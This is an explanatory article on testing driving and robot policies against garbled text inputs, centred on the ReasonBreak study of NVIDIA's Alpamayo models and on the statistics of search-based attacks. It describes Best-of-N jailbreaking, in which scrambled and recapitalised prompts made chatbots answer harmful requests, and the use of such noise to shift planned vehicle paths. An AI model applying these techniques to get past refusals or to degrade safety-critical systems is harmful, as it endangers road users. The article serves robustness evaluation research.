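# Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation of adversarial inputs to driving and robot policies

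## Policies, perturbed inputs and the two ways of testing them

In robotics and automated driving, a policy is a model that maps what a robot or vehicle observes to actions, such as steering a car or moving a robot arm. Its inputs can be corrupted by accident or through tampering, and researchers commonly test the effects in two ways. In open-loop evaluation, they score the policy's outputs on recorded observations, which the outputs cannot change. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator or real machine carries out the actions, which affect what the policy observes next.

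Driving software traditionally uses separate modules to detect objects, predict where they will move and plan a path. An end-to-end policy does all of this in a single network. Vision-language-action (VLA) models take images and text as input and output actions or a planned path, sometimes with written reasoning. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) write the general form as *a* = *H*(*F*(*x*)) in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. The input *x* contains camera images, text and facts about the vehicle such as its speed. *F* is a large vision-language model that combines these inputs into an internal representation, and *H* turns that representation into the action *a*. An action can be a steering angle with throttle and brake values, a phrase such as "turn left", or a list of waypoints, which are positions the vehicle should reach at set times. A VLA model for a robot arm has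 the same structure but outputs movements of the arm and gripper.

For example, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 by default takes four frames from each of four cameras, a short history of the car's own motion, and text, according to its model card, *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026). The model returns a written explanation of the driving decision and a path of 64 waypoints, one for every tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds.

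A perturbation is a change to the input that should leave its meaning intact. A person who reads "trun lfet" still knows which way to go, and a slightly blurred photograph of a street still shows the street. If the text were unreadable, a policy's failure on it would not be much of a weakness. Evaluators usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of scenes or runs in which a perturbation meets a stated condition, such as moving the planned path a metre further from the correct one.

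### One street scene, tested both ways

A recording might show a car following a delivery van along a two-lane street. When the van brakes, the car's human driver brakes too and stays in lane. An evaluator then garbles the text that goes with the camera images but leaves the images unchanged.

In an open-loop test, the policy receives the recorded frames and the garbled text and returns a path, but no vehicle follows it. The evaluator compares this path with the human driver's, usually by average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the two. If the path drifts toward the centre line and has an ADE of 1.5 metres, while the path from clean text has an ADE of 0.4 metres, the excess deviation is 1.1 metres. Subtracting the clean error avoids attributing the policy's ordinary mistakes to the attack. The next recorded frame shows the street from the middle of the lane, where the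 human driver was, regardless of what the policy planned.

Many policies sample several paths for one scene, and evaluators then often use min-ADE, the error of the best path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on the first Alpamayo model, takes the best of six. This measure is lenient because a policy can score well with one good path even if the other five are bad.

In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the car along the planned path and renders the view from its new position. If the garbled text has shifted the car 20 centimetres to the left, the next images show the street from there, and the policy has to plan from that position. It may steer back, or it may carry on toward the centre line and meet an oncoming car that the human driver never came near. One complete run is called a rollout. The evaluator scores whether the car hit something, whether it left the road, and how far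 it strayed from the recorded positions.

AlpaSim, NVIDIA's simulator, reconstructs a recorded drive in three dimensions and synthesises camera images from positions the original car never occupied. A controller follows the planned path, and a simple model of vehicle dynamics calculates the resulting motion. In the tests that *Alpamayo-R1* describes, however, the other cars and the pedestrians kept to their recorded paths. Only the tested car ran in closed loop, so the van in the example would brake at the same moment even if the tested car had already swerved out beside it.

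Open-loop scores are an unreliable guide to driving performance even on unperturbed inputs. Hu and colleagues list both open-loop and closed-loop scores for models on the Bench2Drive benchmark. UniAD-Base had a lower mean path error than ThinkTwice (0.73 metres against 0.95), but it also had a worse closed-loop driving score (45.81 against 62.44, where higher is better). The two measures are still somewhat related, since TCP had both the largest path error and the lowest driving score. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* gives the usual reason for the gap, which is that a small planning error can change later observations, interactions and risk.

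Papers use the terms "open-loop" and "closed-loop" inconsistently, so their labels need checking. Hu and colleagues, for example, call the popular benchmark NAVSIM a closed-loop environment in their text but title its results table "Open-Loop Planning". For studying perturbations, NAVSIM is an open-loop test, because it rolls one planned path forward for a few seconds through a recorded scene and never gives the policy a new image from the position the vehicle has reached.

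Robotics papers also use "open-loop" for blind execution, which means carrying out several planned actions without using new observations. A controller that receives 64 waypoints might follow only the first before getting a new plan. It might instead follow ten, and no new image would affect the car during the second that takes. In an open-loop test, no machine carries out the planned actions, but blind execution can happen in a closed-loop test because the car still moves and the next images come from its new position.

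### Component tests and system tests

Security researchers made a similar distinction before VLA models reached driving. In *SoK*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) surveyed 53 papers on attacks and defences for the AI in automated vehicles. What they call a component-level test measures the effect on one module, such as the object detector, without the rest of the software or the control loop. A system-level test measures how the vehicle drives with the full software and closed-loop control, either on a real vehicle or in simulation.

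The survey splits the papers into 63 entries. Of these, 90.5% tested components and 25.4% tested systems, so only about ten entries did both, and 74.6% tested only components. Shen and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since a component test needs neither a car nor a simulator. By contrast, every attack study on drones tested the whole system. These counts cover papers from 2017 to 2021, nearly all of them about modular software, and are not an estimate of current practice.

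The difference still matters because an attack that fools one component may not affect the rest of the system. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack can fool a camera's object detector up to 98% of the time and still leave object tracking unaffected, because a tracker can carry an object across frames in which the detector misses it. They also attacked stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and found that component-level and system-level results often contradicted each other.

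This distinction combines how much of the software a test includes with whether the loop is closed, but the two don't always go together. An open-loop test of an end-to-end policy such as Alpamayo runs nearly all of the software, from camera image to planned path, but without feedback. The distinction also doesn't cover how the evaluator chose the perturbation.

### Searching and feedback are separate choices

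In a search, the evaluator tries many garbled versions of a prompt on the policy, looks at the outputs, and keeps one that does damage. The number of tries allowed on a scene is the query budget, *N*. In a random test, the evaluator draws one garbled version and keeps it whatever the policy does. Both methods can use the same noise generator. A search with a budget of one is a random test, because there is only one version to choose from.

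Either way of picking perturbations works with recorded scenes or with a running simulator, which makes four kinds of test.

| | Fixed observations (open loop) | Responsive observations (closed loop) |
|---|---|---|
| Searched perturbation | Try up to *N* corruptions of one recorded scene; count a success if any of them works. Measures manipulability: how far someone who may search can move the output. | Run whole rollouts under different corruptions and compare how they end (rollout-level search). Measures the worst driving that a search can find. |
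| Random perturbation | Apply one random corruption to each recorded scene. Measures the typical immediate error. | Apply a random corruption at each step while the policy drives. Measures accumulated harm: damage that arises because earlier errors alter later observations and actions. |

If the evaluator holds the scenes, the noise and the success condition constant, two tests in the same row differ only in feedback, and two in the same column differ only in search. Tests on a diagonal differ in both, so if their results differ, the evaluator can't tell which change was responsible.

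"Random" is a slightly loose label for the bottom row. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) corrupted the camera images of two driving models in the CARLA simulator with blur, coloured interference strips and ghost objects. Driving scores fell by up to 99%, on a single route of 1,130 metres. The attacker could tune a perturbation on a substitute model beforehand but could not query the model under attack. Some of these corruptions were therefore far from random noise, but the study belongs at the bottom right because no one selected them by their effect on the tested policy.

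### ReasonBreak: garbled text and two driving models

*ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, May 2026) ran one test with search and one with feedback on the same two policies, Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5. It measured damage to the planned or driven path separately from changes in the written reasoning.

Their attacker is weak by the standards of the field. The attacker can send inputs and read the reasoning and path the model returns, but cannot inspect its parameters, architecture or confidence scores. The attacker also cannot alter the camera images or the meaning of the text. New instructions and nonsense words are forbidden, so the only permitted changes are altered capitals, scrambled words and character-level noise. Teymoorianfard and colleagues justify this with imperfect language interfaces, such as speech recognition that mishears a passenger in a noisy car.

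That justification fits the main experiments only loosely. They corrupt the models' default prompt, which is 29 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word). Software would normally supply such a prompt as a fixed string, so speech recognition would have no chance to garble it. The justification better fits another experiment, which corrupts the navigation commands that Alpamayo 1.5 also accepts. NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) gives "Turn left in 200m" as its example of such a command.

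Alpamayo 1 and Alpamayo 1.5 differ in more than one way, which limits what comparing them can prove. Teymoorianfard and colleagues say Alpamayo 1 was trained with supervised learning, which imitates recorded examples, and that Alpamayo 1.5 adds reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. But *Alpamayo-R1*, the paper behind the first model, also describes a reinforcement-learning stage. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), a summary of the product line, lists a different vision-language backbone for each version as well. If 1.5 is less affected by garbled text, reinforcement learning is one of several possible explanations.

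After the study, on August 4, 2026, NVIDIA released the weights of a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, which is more than three times as large. NVIDIA describes the whole family as "teacher" models that run in the cloud, from which developers derive smaller models for the car. ReasonBreak does not test whether these smaller models inherit the teachers' weakness.

For the open-loop test, Teymoorianfard and colleagues took 195 samples from NVIDIA's public collection of recorded drives and searched for a damaging corruption of the prompt on each, with up to 100 tries. For the closed-loop test, they ran 50 reconstructed clips in AlpaSim and drew one random corruption each time the simulator called the model. They did not search there because, they argue, a car calls its model too often to try many prompts at every step. The closed-loop corruptions are therefore chosen without looking at the model's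 outputs and amount to random noise. The closed-loop sample is also small, so each clip accounts for two percentage points of the success rate. NVIDIA's own evaluation of Alpamayo 2 Super used 913 closed-loop scenarios.

ReasonBreak falls in the top left and bottom right of the table because it tests search with fixed observations and random corruption with feedback. For Alpamayo 1, the success rate against the path was 33.6% in the first test and 72% in the second. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the second test also dropped the search and changed the scenes and success conditions.

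The other two cells are empty because no one in the study searched over whole rollouts or tested a single random corruption on a fixed scene. The second test would have needed the least computation of the four. Teymoorianfard and colleagues come near it when they plot open-loop success against the query budget, since a search with very few queries is close to one random try, but the open-loop success rates in their tables all come from searches.

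## Searching for a damaging input on a fixed scene

Teymoorianfard and colleagues took their open-loop search method, Best-of-N, from research on chatbots. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) used it to make language models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse. A program scrambled the letters of each request, changed its capitalization and altered single characters, then tried again with new random changes until the model complied or the program reached 10,000 attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain text, 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. ReasonBreak applies the same three kinds of changes to driving prompts.

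### One search, step by step

The evaluator picks a recorded scene and holds the camera images and the car's motion history fixed. The search then runs as follows:

1. Draw a corrupted version of the text at random.
2. Run the policy on the images and the corrupted text.
3. Test the output against the success condition.
4. Stop if the output meets the condition or if this was try number *N*. Otherwise go back to step 1.

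The search draws every corruption from the same random generator, regardless of how the policy responded to earlier ones.

ReasonBreak counts an input as successful against the planned path when the excess deviation, measured with min-ADE, is more than one metre. That is large compared with the error on the clean prompt, which averaged 0.93 metres in one of the study's comparisons. For the written reasoning, a separate language model splits each explanation into the object that matters, its relation to the car, the risk it implies and the planned action. It then scores from 0 to 1 how much each part differs from the policy's explanation on clean text, and a score above a threshold counts as a success. Two further success conditions concern the length of the reasoning. A "slowdown" at least doubles the number of reasoning tokens, which also slows the model's response, and a "denial of service"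 leaves no reasoning at all.

Teymoorianfard and colleagues define the open-loop success rate as

ASR = E[ **1**(there is some *i* ≤ *N* with *C*ᵢ = 1) ]

Here *C*ᵢ is 1 if try *i* meets the condition and 0 otherwise. The indicator **1**(…) is 1 if at least one try on the scene meets the condition, and E averages over scenes. A scene counts the same whether the first success comes on the third try or the ninety-seventh.

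### From the chance per try to the success rate

Suppose a single random corruption has a chance *p* of success on a given scene. The tries are independent, so all *N* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Stopping early saves queries but doesn't change this probability. Scenes have different values of *p*, so the expected success rate for the whole test is the average

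ASR(*N*) = 1 − E[(1 − *p*)^*N*]

As an invented example, suppose 30% of scenes are fragile, with *p* = 0.05, and the other 70% are sturdy, with *p* = 0.0005. One try per scene succeeds 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.0005 = 1.5% of the time. With 100 tries per scene, the probability that at least one succeeds is 99.4% for a fragile scene and 4.9% for a sturdy one, so the search succeeds on 0.3 × 0.994 + 0.7 × 0.049 = 33% of scenes. The right-hand column of the table gives the result if every scene had the same *p* of 1.5%.

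| Query budget *N* | Fragile and sturdy scenes | All scenes alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 12% | 14% |
| 100 | 33% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 100% |

Two policies can therefore do equally well against one random corruption and very differently against a search. If a policy's failures are concentrated in a few scenes, the search soon finds them, and its remaining tries go to scenes that hardly ever fail. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, saw this effect in chatbots when they raised the temperature, which makes outputs more random. The single-try success rate stayed near 20% at most settings, but the rate for the best of 49 tries rose because many prompts had gone from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which becomes a decent chance over 49 tries.

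The example also shows why a flat curve is weak evidence of a ceiling. The success rate rises only from 31% to 33% between 60 and 100 tries, because the search has already found a damaging input for nearly all the fragile scenes, but the rate reaches 58% by 1,000 tries. Teymoorianfard and colleagues chose a budget of 100 partly because most of their curves were close to flat there. The flatness makes 100 a sensible budget, but it doesn't mean the remaining scenes are safe.

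ReasonBreak's query counts suggest that real scenes differ in much this way. On Alpamayo 1, the search moved the path on 33.6% of scenes, and successful searches took 18.6 queries on average. That average must exclude failed searches, since two thirds of the scenes used all 100 queries. If all scenes had the same *p*, a 33.6% success rate would imply *p* = 0.4%, and the successes would be spread almost evenly over the 100 queries, with a mean of about 47. The invented mixture gives a mean of about 23, much closer to the reported 18.6.

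### The dispute over the power law

Hughes and colleagues fitted their success rates with a power law, −log(ASR) = *a* · *N*^(−*b*), where *a* and *b* are constants for each model. Every tenfold increase in the budget *N* divides −log(ASR) by the same factor. Once most attacks succeed, −log(ASR) is nearly equal to the failure rate, so the failure rate falls by about that factor too. From the first 1,000 attempts, they predicted the success rate on text at 10,000 attempts with an average error of 4.4 percentage points.

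No single prompt shows this slow decline. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which falls exponentially. The average over prompts declines more slowly because, as the budget grows, the remaining failures come increasingly from the hardest prompts. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how many prompts have a *p* close to zero. Differences in difficulty also seem to come largely from the prompts rather than the models. When Hughes and colleagues ranked prompts by the number of attempts they took, the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

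Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, accepts the averaging formula but disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, log *p* is roughly normally distributed across prompts, so the exponent keeps growing with *N*. Biroli tested this on open language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters with up to 400 harmful prompts. The measured exponent rose from 0.1 at *N* = 2 to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 tries, with no sign of levelling off. On two language models, a fit to the first 100 perturbations predicted the failure rate at up to 10,000 perturbations to within a factor of about 1.2. An earlier statistical model that implies a fixed exponent was off by factors of about 1.7 and nearly 2. Most of these experiments added noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, although a check with character-level noise supported the same structure.

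Results from Hughes and colleagues suggest the same. Their forecasts were too low for the models that the search broke most often, as one would expect if failures disappear faster than a power law predicts.

Biroli also explains why some researchers have seen the failure rate switch to an exponential decline at large budgets. With a finite set of prompts, the attack eventually fails only on the hardest one, which then determines the rest of the curve. ReasonBreak has 195 scenes, so at large budgets a few of the hardest would determine the shape of its curve. A fitted exponent is therefore not a reliable way to extend that curve from 100 queries to 10,000.

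### What the search did to Alpamayo

The success rates and query counts below are for a budget of 100. The collision columns show the change in percentage points from the same model's clean output and include only the scenes where the search succeeded.

| What had to change | Alpamayo 1: ASR | Mean queries | Collisions | Alpamayo 1.5: ASR | Mean queries | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
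| Reasoning: object | 76.5% | 10.2 | −0.53 | 43.6% | 10.5 | +1.41 |
| Reasoning: relation | 88.9% | 6.8 | −0.79 | 62.6% | 9.8 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning: implied risk | 85.0% | 7.6 | −0.60 | 52.0% | 9.8 | +0.99 |
| Reasoning: planned action | 83.2% | 8.3 | −1.36 | 42.9% | 10.5 | +1.19 |
| Reasoning: overall | 83.6% | 9.4 | −0.85 | 42.2% | 8.9 | 0.00 |
| Reasoning twice as long | 24.8% | 31.9 | −2.40 | 10.2% | 12.1 | +5.06 |
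| No reasoning | 4.7% | 37.4 | +2.22 | 8.8% | 15.8 | +5.75 |
| Path a metre worse | 33.6% | 18.6 | +5.81 | 11.5% | 21.5 | +10.68 |

The search changed what the models wrote far more often than where they planned to drive. Alpamayo 1.5 was more robust than Alpamayo 1 on every row except the one for missing reasoning. The search doubled the reasoning length of Alpamayo 1.5 after 12.1 queries on average, against 31.9 for Alpamayo 1, but did so on fewer than half as many scenes, so a low query count doesn't mean that an attack is easy. The search seems to succeed quickly against Alpamayo 1.5 on a small group of scenes and hardly ever on a much larger group.

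Corrupting Alpamayo 1.5's navigation commands, the more realistic case, gave similar figures of 12.4% for the path and 36% to 43% for the meaning of the reasoning.

The reported success rates depend heavily on settings that the evaluator chooses. With Alpamayo 1, raising the corruption strength from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the success rate against the path from 24.8% to 39.2%. The main experiments used 0.4, which Teymoorianfard and colleagues judged strong enough to expose weaknesses while leaving the text readable. Text length mattered more. The success rate against the path was 15.4% with a 12-token prompt, 33.6% with the default 29 tokens and 53.0% with 51 tokens, presumably because a longer text has more places to corrupt. At the same three lengths, the success rates against overall reasoning were 51.0%, 83.6% and 90.5%.

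The success rate also depends on how large a deviation counts as a success. A higher threshold lowers the rate at any budget, and a larger budget recovers some of the loss. Teymoorianfard and colleagues warn that a lenient threshold can overstate the practical risk, while a strict one can hide small deviations that might grow once the car is moving. A success rate is hard to interpret without its budget, corruption strength, text length and threshold.

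### Changed reasoning and unchanged collisions

In an open-loop test, a "collision" means the planned path runs into the recorded position of another road user. On Alpamayo 1, rewriting the reasoning didn't increase collisions, which fell slightly for all five measures of meaning and for doubled length. The drop is too small to count as an improvement. The search changed the planned action on about 162 scenes, so a fall of 1.36 percentage points is about two scenes. The other danger measures also barely changed. Near-encounters rose by less than one percentage point for all five measures of meaning, and the shortest time to a collision fell by at most 36 milliseconds from roughly a second.

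On Alpamayo 1.5, changing the meaning of the reasoning left the collision rate unchanged on two measures and raised it by 1.0 to 1.4 points on the other three. Teymoorianfard and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the model more robust overall but more prone to dangerous failures when an attack succeeds. Each increase amounts to about one scene, which is too little to support this suggestion on its own.

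A separate experiment makes it more plausible that the two models differ in this respect. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) replaced the models' reasoning with text of their own and left every other input unchanged. On an empty road, reasoning that described a pedestrian shortened the distance Alpamayo 1.5 planned to cover in two seconds by 0.35 metres. The effects on Alpamayo 1 were three to five times weaker. If the reasoning affects Alpamayo 1's path so little, a search could rewrite most of it without causing more collisions. The exact sizes of the effects are uncertain because the experiment used simulated images unlike the models' training data, and Nguyen and colleagues treat their figures as upper bounds.

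When the attack targeted the path itself, collisions rose from 9.8% to 15.6% of the scenes where the attack succeeded for Alpamayo 1, or from about six scenes to ten, and from none to two or three for Alpamayo 1.5. These attacks look worse than the reasoning attacks partly because the search selected for bad paths. It stopped at the first path that was a metre worse than the reference, and a path that far off is more likely to hit something whatever caused the error. The reasoning attacks don't select for a bad path, so they are better evidence of how a garbled prompt usually affects the path.

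### In what sense the result is an upper bound

Teymoorianfard and colleagues call their open-loop test a "capability upper bound". The term is fair for an attacker who uses the same noise on the same scenes with fewer tries, since that attacker cannot expect to do better.

As a statement about the policy's worst behaviour, the label is the wrong way round. Let *e*(*t′*) be the error that a corrupted text *t′* causes on a scene, and for the moment let the policy always give the same output for the same input. Then

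largest *e* among the *N* texts tried ≤ largest *e* among all texts the noise can produce ≤ largest *e* among all changes that preserve the meaning

The search measures the quantity on the left. Trying more texts can raise this quantity but not lower it, so a finite search gives a lower bound on the worst case. If every attempt fails, the evaluator knows only that 100 random corruptions did no damage. The success rate is also a lower bound, on the share of scenes where some harmless-looking change would move the path.

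The gap could be wide, because random typing errors are one narrow family of changes and nothing in the search steers it toward the damaging ones. In a 2026 competition on attacking driving models that answer questions about a scene, contestants could alter both the camera images and the end of each question. In *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that several leading teams didn't change the questions and put most of their effort into the images. This shows that attackers have plenty of options besides changing the text. It doesn't prove that images are the weaker point in general, because the scoring rules penalised added text.

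### The clean prompt as a control

Alpamayo can produce different outputs for the same input, contrary to the assumption behind the inequality above. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the model writes its reasoning token by token and then turns random noise into a path. If the token choices are also random, the reasoning can change between runs too. NVIDIA's sample code for the newer Alpamayo 2 Super sets the temperature to 0.6, which leaves some randomness in the token choices. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports that Alpamayo 1 returns a single path per query by default. In that case, min-ADE is the error of that one path, with no other samples to offset an unlucky draw.

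So each of the 100 tries changes both the typing errors and the model's random draw. To separate their effects, an evaluator can submit the clean prompt up to 100 times on the same scenes, with the same success condition. Any successes would then come from the random draw alone. Teymoorianfard and colleagues compare each corrupted output with the model's default output on clean text, but they don't report repeating the clean prompt this way.

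The omission could matter a great deal. Suppose that on every scene an ordinary rerun on clean text has a 0.4% chance of coming out a metre worse than the reference. A single rerun would almost never look like a successful attack, but at least one of 100 reruns would on 33% of scenes, which is about the success rate the search achieved against the path of Alpamayo 1.

Taking the reference from a single run makes the problem worse. If the policy's clean error on a scene is usually about 1.5 metres but was 0.4 metres on the reference run, an ordinary output has an excess deviation of 1.1 metres and counts as a success. All 100 tries on that scene are compared with the same unusually low reference error.

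A search can overstate the damage a corruption does, even when the damage is real. In the invented scenes above, each try with the garbled text had a 5% chance of failure on fragile scenes and a 0.05% chance on sturdy ones. If the clean text's chances are 2% and 0.02%, the corruption makes failure two and a half times as likely on any single try. At *N* = 100, however, the search finds a failure in 27% of scenes with the clean text and 33% with the garbled text. Reporting only the 33% would hide that most of it comes from the policy's own randomness.

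Chatbot research has examples of both large and small baselines. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful prompts, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as harmful. In an earlier study of the same prompts, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods had reached 88% on Llama 2, although with a different judge of success. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that any attack scored by its best result over many tries should have to beat repeating the unmodified prompt.

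Hughes and colleagues ran this comparison, using 500 unaltered repeats as the baseline. At *N* = 500, their attack succeeded on 56% of requests to GPT-4o, 22 times the baseline, and on 24% of requests to Gemini Pro, 3.5 times the baseline. Typing errors can therefore do much more than repetition, but the advantage varied a lot between models, so it can't be assumed for Alpamayo.

ReasonBreak's results give some idea of how much chance could explain. It can't explain everything, because stronger corruption raises the success rate. But the rate against the path was still 24.8% at the weakest setting, and no one measured it at zero corruption, which is the missing control. The results for short prompts are more useful. Corrupted 12-token prompts moved the path on 15.4% of scenes. If the policy's randomness doesn't depend much on prompt length, and corruption doesn't make the policy more accurate,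 then chance accounts for no more than about 15 of the 33.6 points, and most of the effect on the path is real.

The reasoning results are less certain because, by the same argument, chance could explain up to 51 of the 83.6 percentage points for overall reasoning. Teymoorianfard and colleagues also tested a defence that fixes capitals, stray characters and misspelt words in the text before it reaches the model. This cut the success rate for overall reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. The remaining successes could come from errors that the repair missed, or from rewording that would have occurred in the model's explanation without an attack.

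The study's closest test to a clean control used well-formed prompts with malicious content. These changed the reasoning scores by only 0.08 to 0.19 on average, and the path error was slightly lower than with the neutral prompt. These averages don't rule out large effects on individual outputs. A mean score of 0.12 could come from small wording changes in every output or from a complete change in about one output in eight. If those complete changes were spread evenly over the scenes, a search with 100 tries on one scene would almost always find one.

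Fixing the random seed is another way to separate the two effects. Nguyen and colleagues gave the model the same seed with and without their replacement text. As a check, they fed each model its own reasoning back through the replacement procedure, and the output did not change in any of the 24 experiments. An evaluator of garbled prompts could pair the runs in the same way. One seed wouldn't be enough, because a trivial change in the text can change a single token choice and, as a result, the rest of the reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues used five or seven seeds per route. Repeating the clean prompt would still be useful, since it shows how much the output varies when nothing is wrong with the text.

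When a search succeeds, evaluators should also rerun the winning prompt. Hughes and colleagues reran each of their successful text prompts 100 times at temperature 1, and the models gave a harmful answer only about 30% of the time. If a garbled command spoiled a driving policy's path on 30% of reruns, engineers could reproduce the weakness and fix it. If it spoiled the path on one rerun in 300, and the clean command did the same, the failure would have come from random sampling rather than the garbling.

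## One random corruption per step in a running simulation

In the closed-loop test, the policy gets a single try at each step, and the path it plans moves the car. Teymoorianfard and colleagues run the following loop until the clip ends:

1. Draw one random corruption of the prompt.
2. Give the policy the current camera images and the corrupted text, once.
3. Move the simulated car along the path that the policy returns.
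4. Render new camera images from the car's new position.
5. Go back to step 1 and draw a fresh corruption.

The typing errors therefore differ from one step to the next, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues did not test repeating the same error. A speech recogniser that misheard a passenger would more likely pass on the same wrong text every time. Repeating one error could push the car the same way at every step, whereas errors that change may partly cancel out.

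### What AlpaSim supplies

NVIDIA built AlpaSim as separate programs for the policy, controller, physics, traffic and camera images, which exchange messages through a central program called the Runtime. An evaluator can therefore corrupt the policy's text without modifying the rest of the simulation.

AlpaSim came with about 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each, and the 50 clips in the attack study come from NVIDIA's public collection of such scenes. *Argus* (2026), a paper on training driving policies through self-play, describes a set-up in which the car follows the recording for the first 1.7 seconds of each scene before the policy takes over.

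AlpaSim also reports incidents, and the main ones here are collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong lane. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) defines driving in the wrong lane as pointing more than 120 degrees away from the lane's direction, so a car that drifts over the centre line while still facing forward may not count at first. *FlashDrive* (2026), a paper on making Alpamayo run faster, describes this measure as noisy near intersections.

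### Turning a drive into a success or a failure

The success condition compares the perturbed drive with a clean drive of the same clip. At step *t*, let *d′*ₜ be the distance from the perturbed car to the place where the human driver was at that moment, and let *d*⁰ₜ be the same distance for the clean car. The excess deviation is

Δₜ = *d′*ₜ − *d*⁰ₜ

The value is negative when the perturbed car is the closer of the two.

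Both distances depend on timing as well as steering. At 36 kilometres per hour a car covers half a metre in a twentieth of a second, so a perturbed car can build up an excess of half a metre by braking slightly early, even while staying in the middle of its lane.

A rollout produces a long series of these values, which the evaluator has to reduce to a yes or a no. Averaging over the whole rollout tends to understate success. The two cars start from the same place, so the early values are close to zero and dilute a large error near the end. Counting any single step above the threshold has the opposite fault, since one brief fluctuation among many steps would be enough. Teymoorianfard and colleagues therefore average over a window of consecutive steps. A rollout counts as a success if it contains at least one window *W*, at least *w* steps long, for which

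(1/|*W*|) · Σ Δₜ > δ

where the sum runs over the steps in *W* and |*W*| is their number. For position, the default threshold δ is 0.5 metres and the default window is four steps.

Three invented rollouts of twelve steps show how the choice of rule matters. All values are in metres.

| | Brief spike | Swerve and recovery | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess deviation, steps 1–6 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2, 0.0, −0.1 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 |
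| Excess deviation, steps 7–12 | 0.0, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.4, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 |
| Largest single step | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Average of all twelve steps | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Highest four-step average | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Longest run of steps above 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

With a threshold of 0.5 metres, all three rollouts count as successes under the single-step rule. None do under the whole-rollout average, even though the slow drift ends more than a metre out and is still growing. Under the four-step average, every rollout except the spike counts as a success.

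The paper gives a second, conflicting version of the rule. In the caption of an appendix table, the excess must be above the threshold at each of *k* + 1 consecutive steps, with *k* = 3 as the default. The swerve fails this test because it stays above 0.5 metres for only two steps. The success rates in that table match the headline results, so the headline results probably use this stricter version. The averaging rule would give the same or higher rates, because four values above 0.5 always average above 0.5.

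### Path deviations on 50 clips

With the default settings, random corruption succeeded against Alpamayo 1's path on 36 of the 50 clips (72%) and against Alpamayo 1.5's path on 24 (48%). The rates fall steeply as the threshold rises.

| Excess deviation required | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 72% | 48% |
| 1.0 m | 58% | 34% |
| 1.5 m | 50% | 30% |
| 2.0 m | 44% | 26% |
| 3.0 m | 32% | 20% |

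With a threshold of three metres, roughly the width of a lane, 16 clips remain for Alpamayo 1 and 10 for Alpamayo 1.5. Teymoorianfard and colleagues prefer the half-metre threshold because it detects drift while it is still small.

Fifty clips leave a wide margin of error. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 58% to 83% for Alpamayo 1 and 35% to 61% for Alpamayo 1.5. The intervals overlap slightly, but two equally vulnerable models would not usually differ by 12 clips by chance. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from having few clips, not any error in what was counted as a success.

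The length of the window has little effect on the success rate. For Alpamayo 1, the rate is 76% if one step above half a metre is enough, 72% if two to six steps in a row are required, and 68% for eleven. For Alpamayo 1.5, it falls from 50% for one step to 46% for six and 40% for eleven. Teymoorianfard and colleagues conclude that the successes aren't momentary spikes. This is right but unsurprising, since a car can't jump half a metre sideways and back within a few steps. Once two cars have separated, whatever the cause, they tend to stay apart for a while.

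### How far apart two clean drives would be

Subtracting a single clean rollout can't guard against the simulator's variability, although Teymoorianfard and colleagues say this is an added benefit. If two runs vary independently, the difference between them varies more than either one does. The rule then searches this noisier series for its worst window.

Suppose an evaluator drives a clip twice with clean text and tosses a coin to decide which drive to call the attack. If either car is more than half a metre further than the other from the human driver's position for four steps in a row, at least one of the two possible labellings counts as a success. On clips where clean drives separate like this, the rule therefore reports success at least half the time with no attack.

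For chance alone to produce the 48%, clean drives would have to separate on between 48% and 96% of clips, depending on how often the worse car changes during a clip. To produce the 72%, they would have to separate on at least 72% of clips, and the worse car would have to change during many of them. Chance alone is therefore a more plausible explanation for the result on Alpamayo 1.5 than for the one on Alpamayo 1. The results could also differ partly because one model drives less steadily on clean text, which would raise its score under the same attack.

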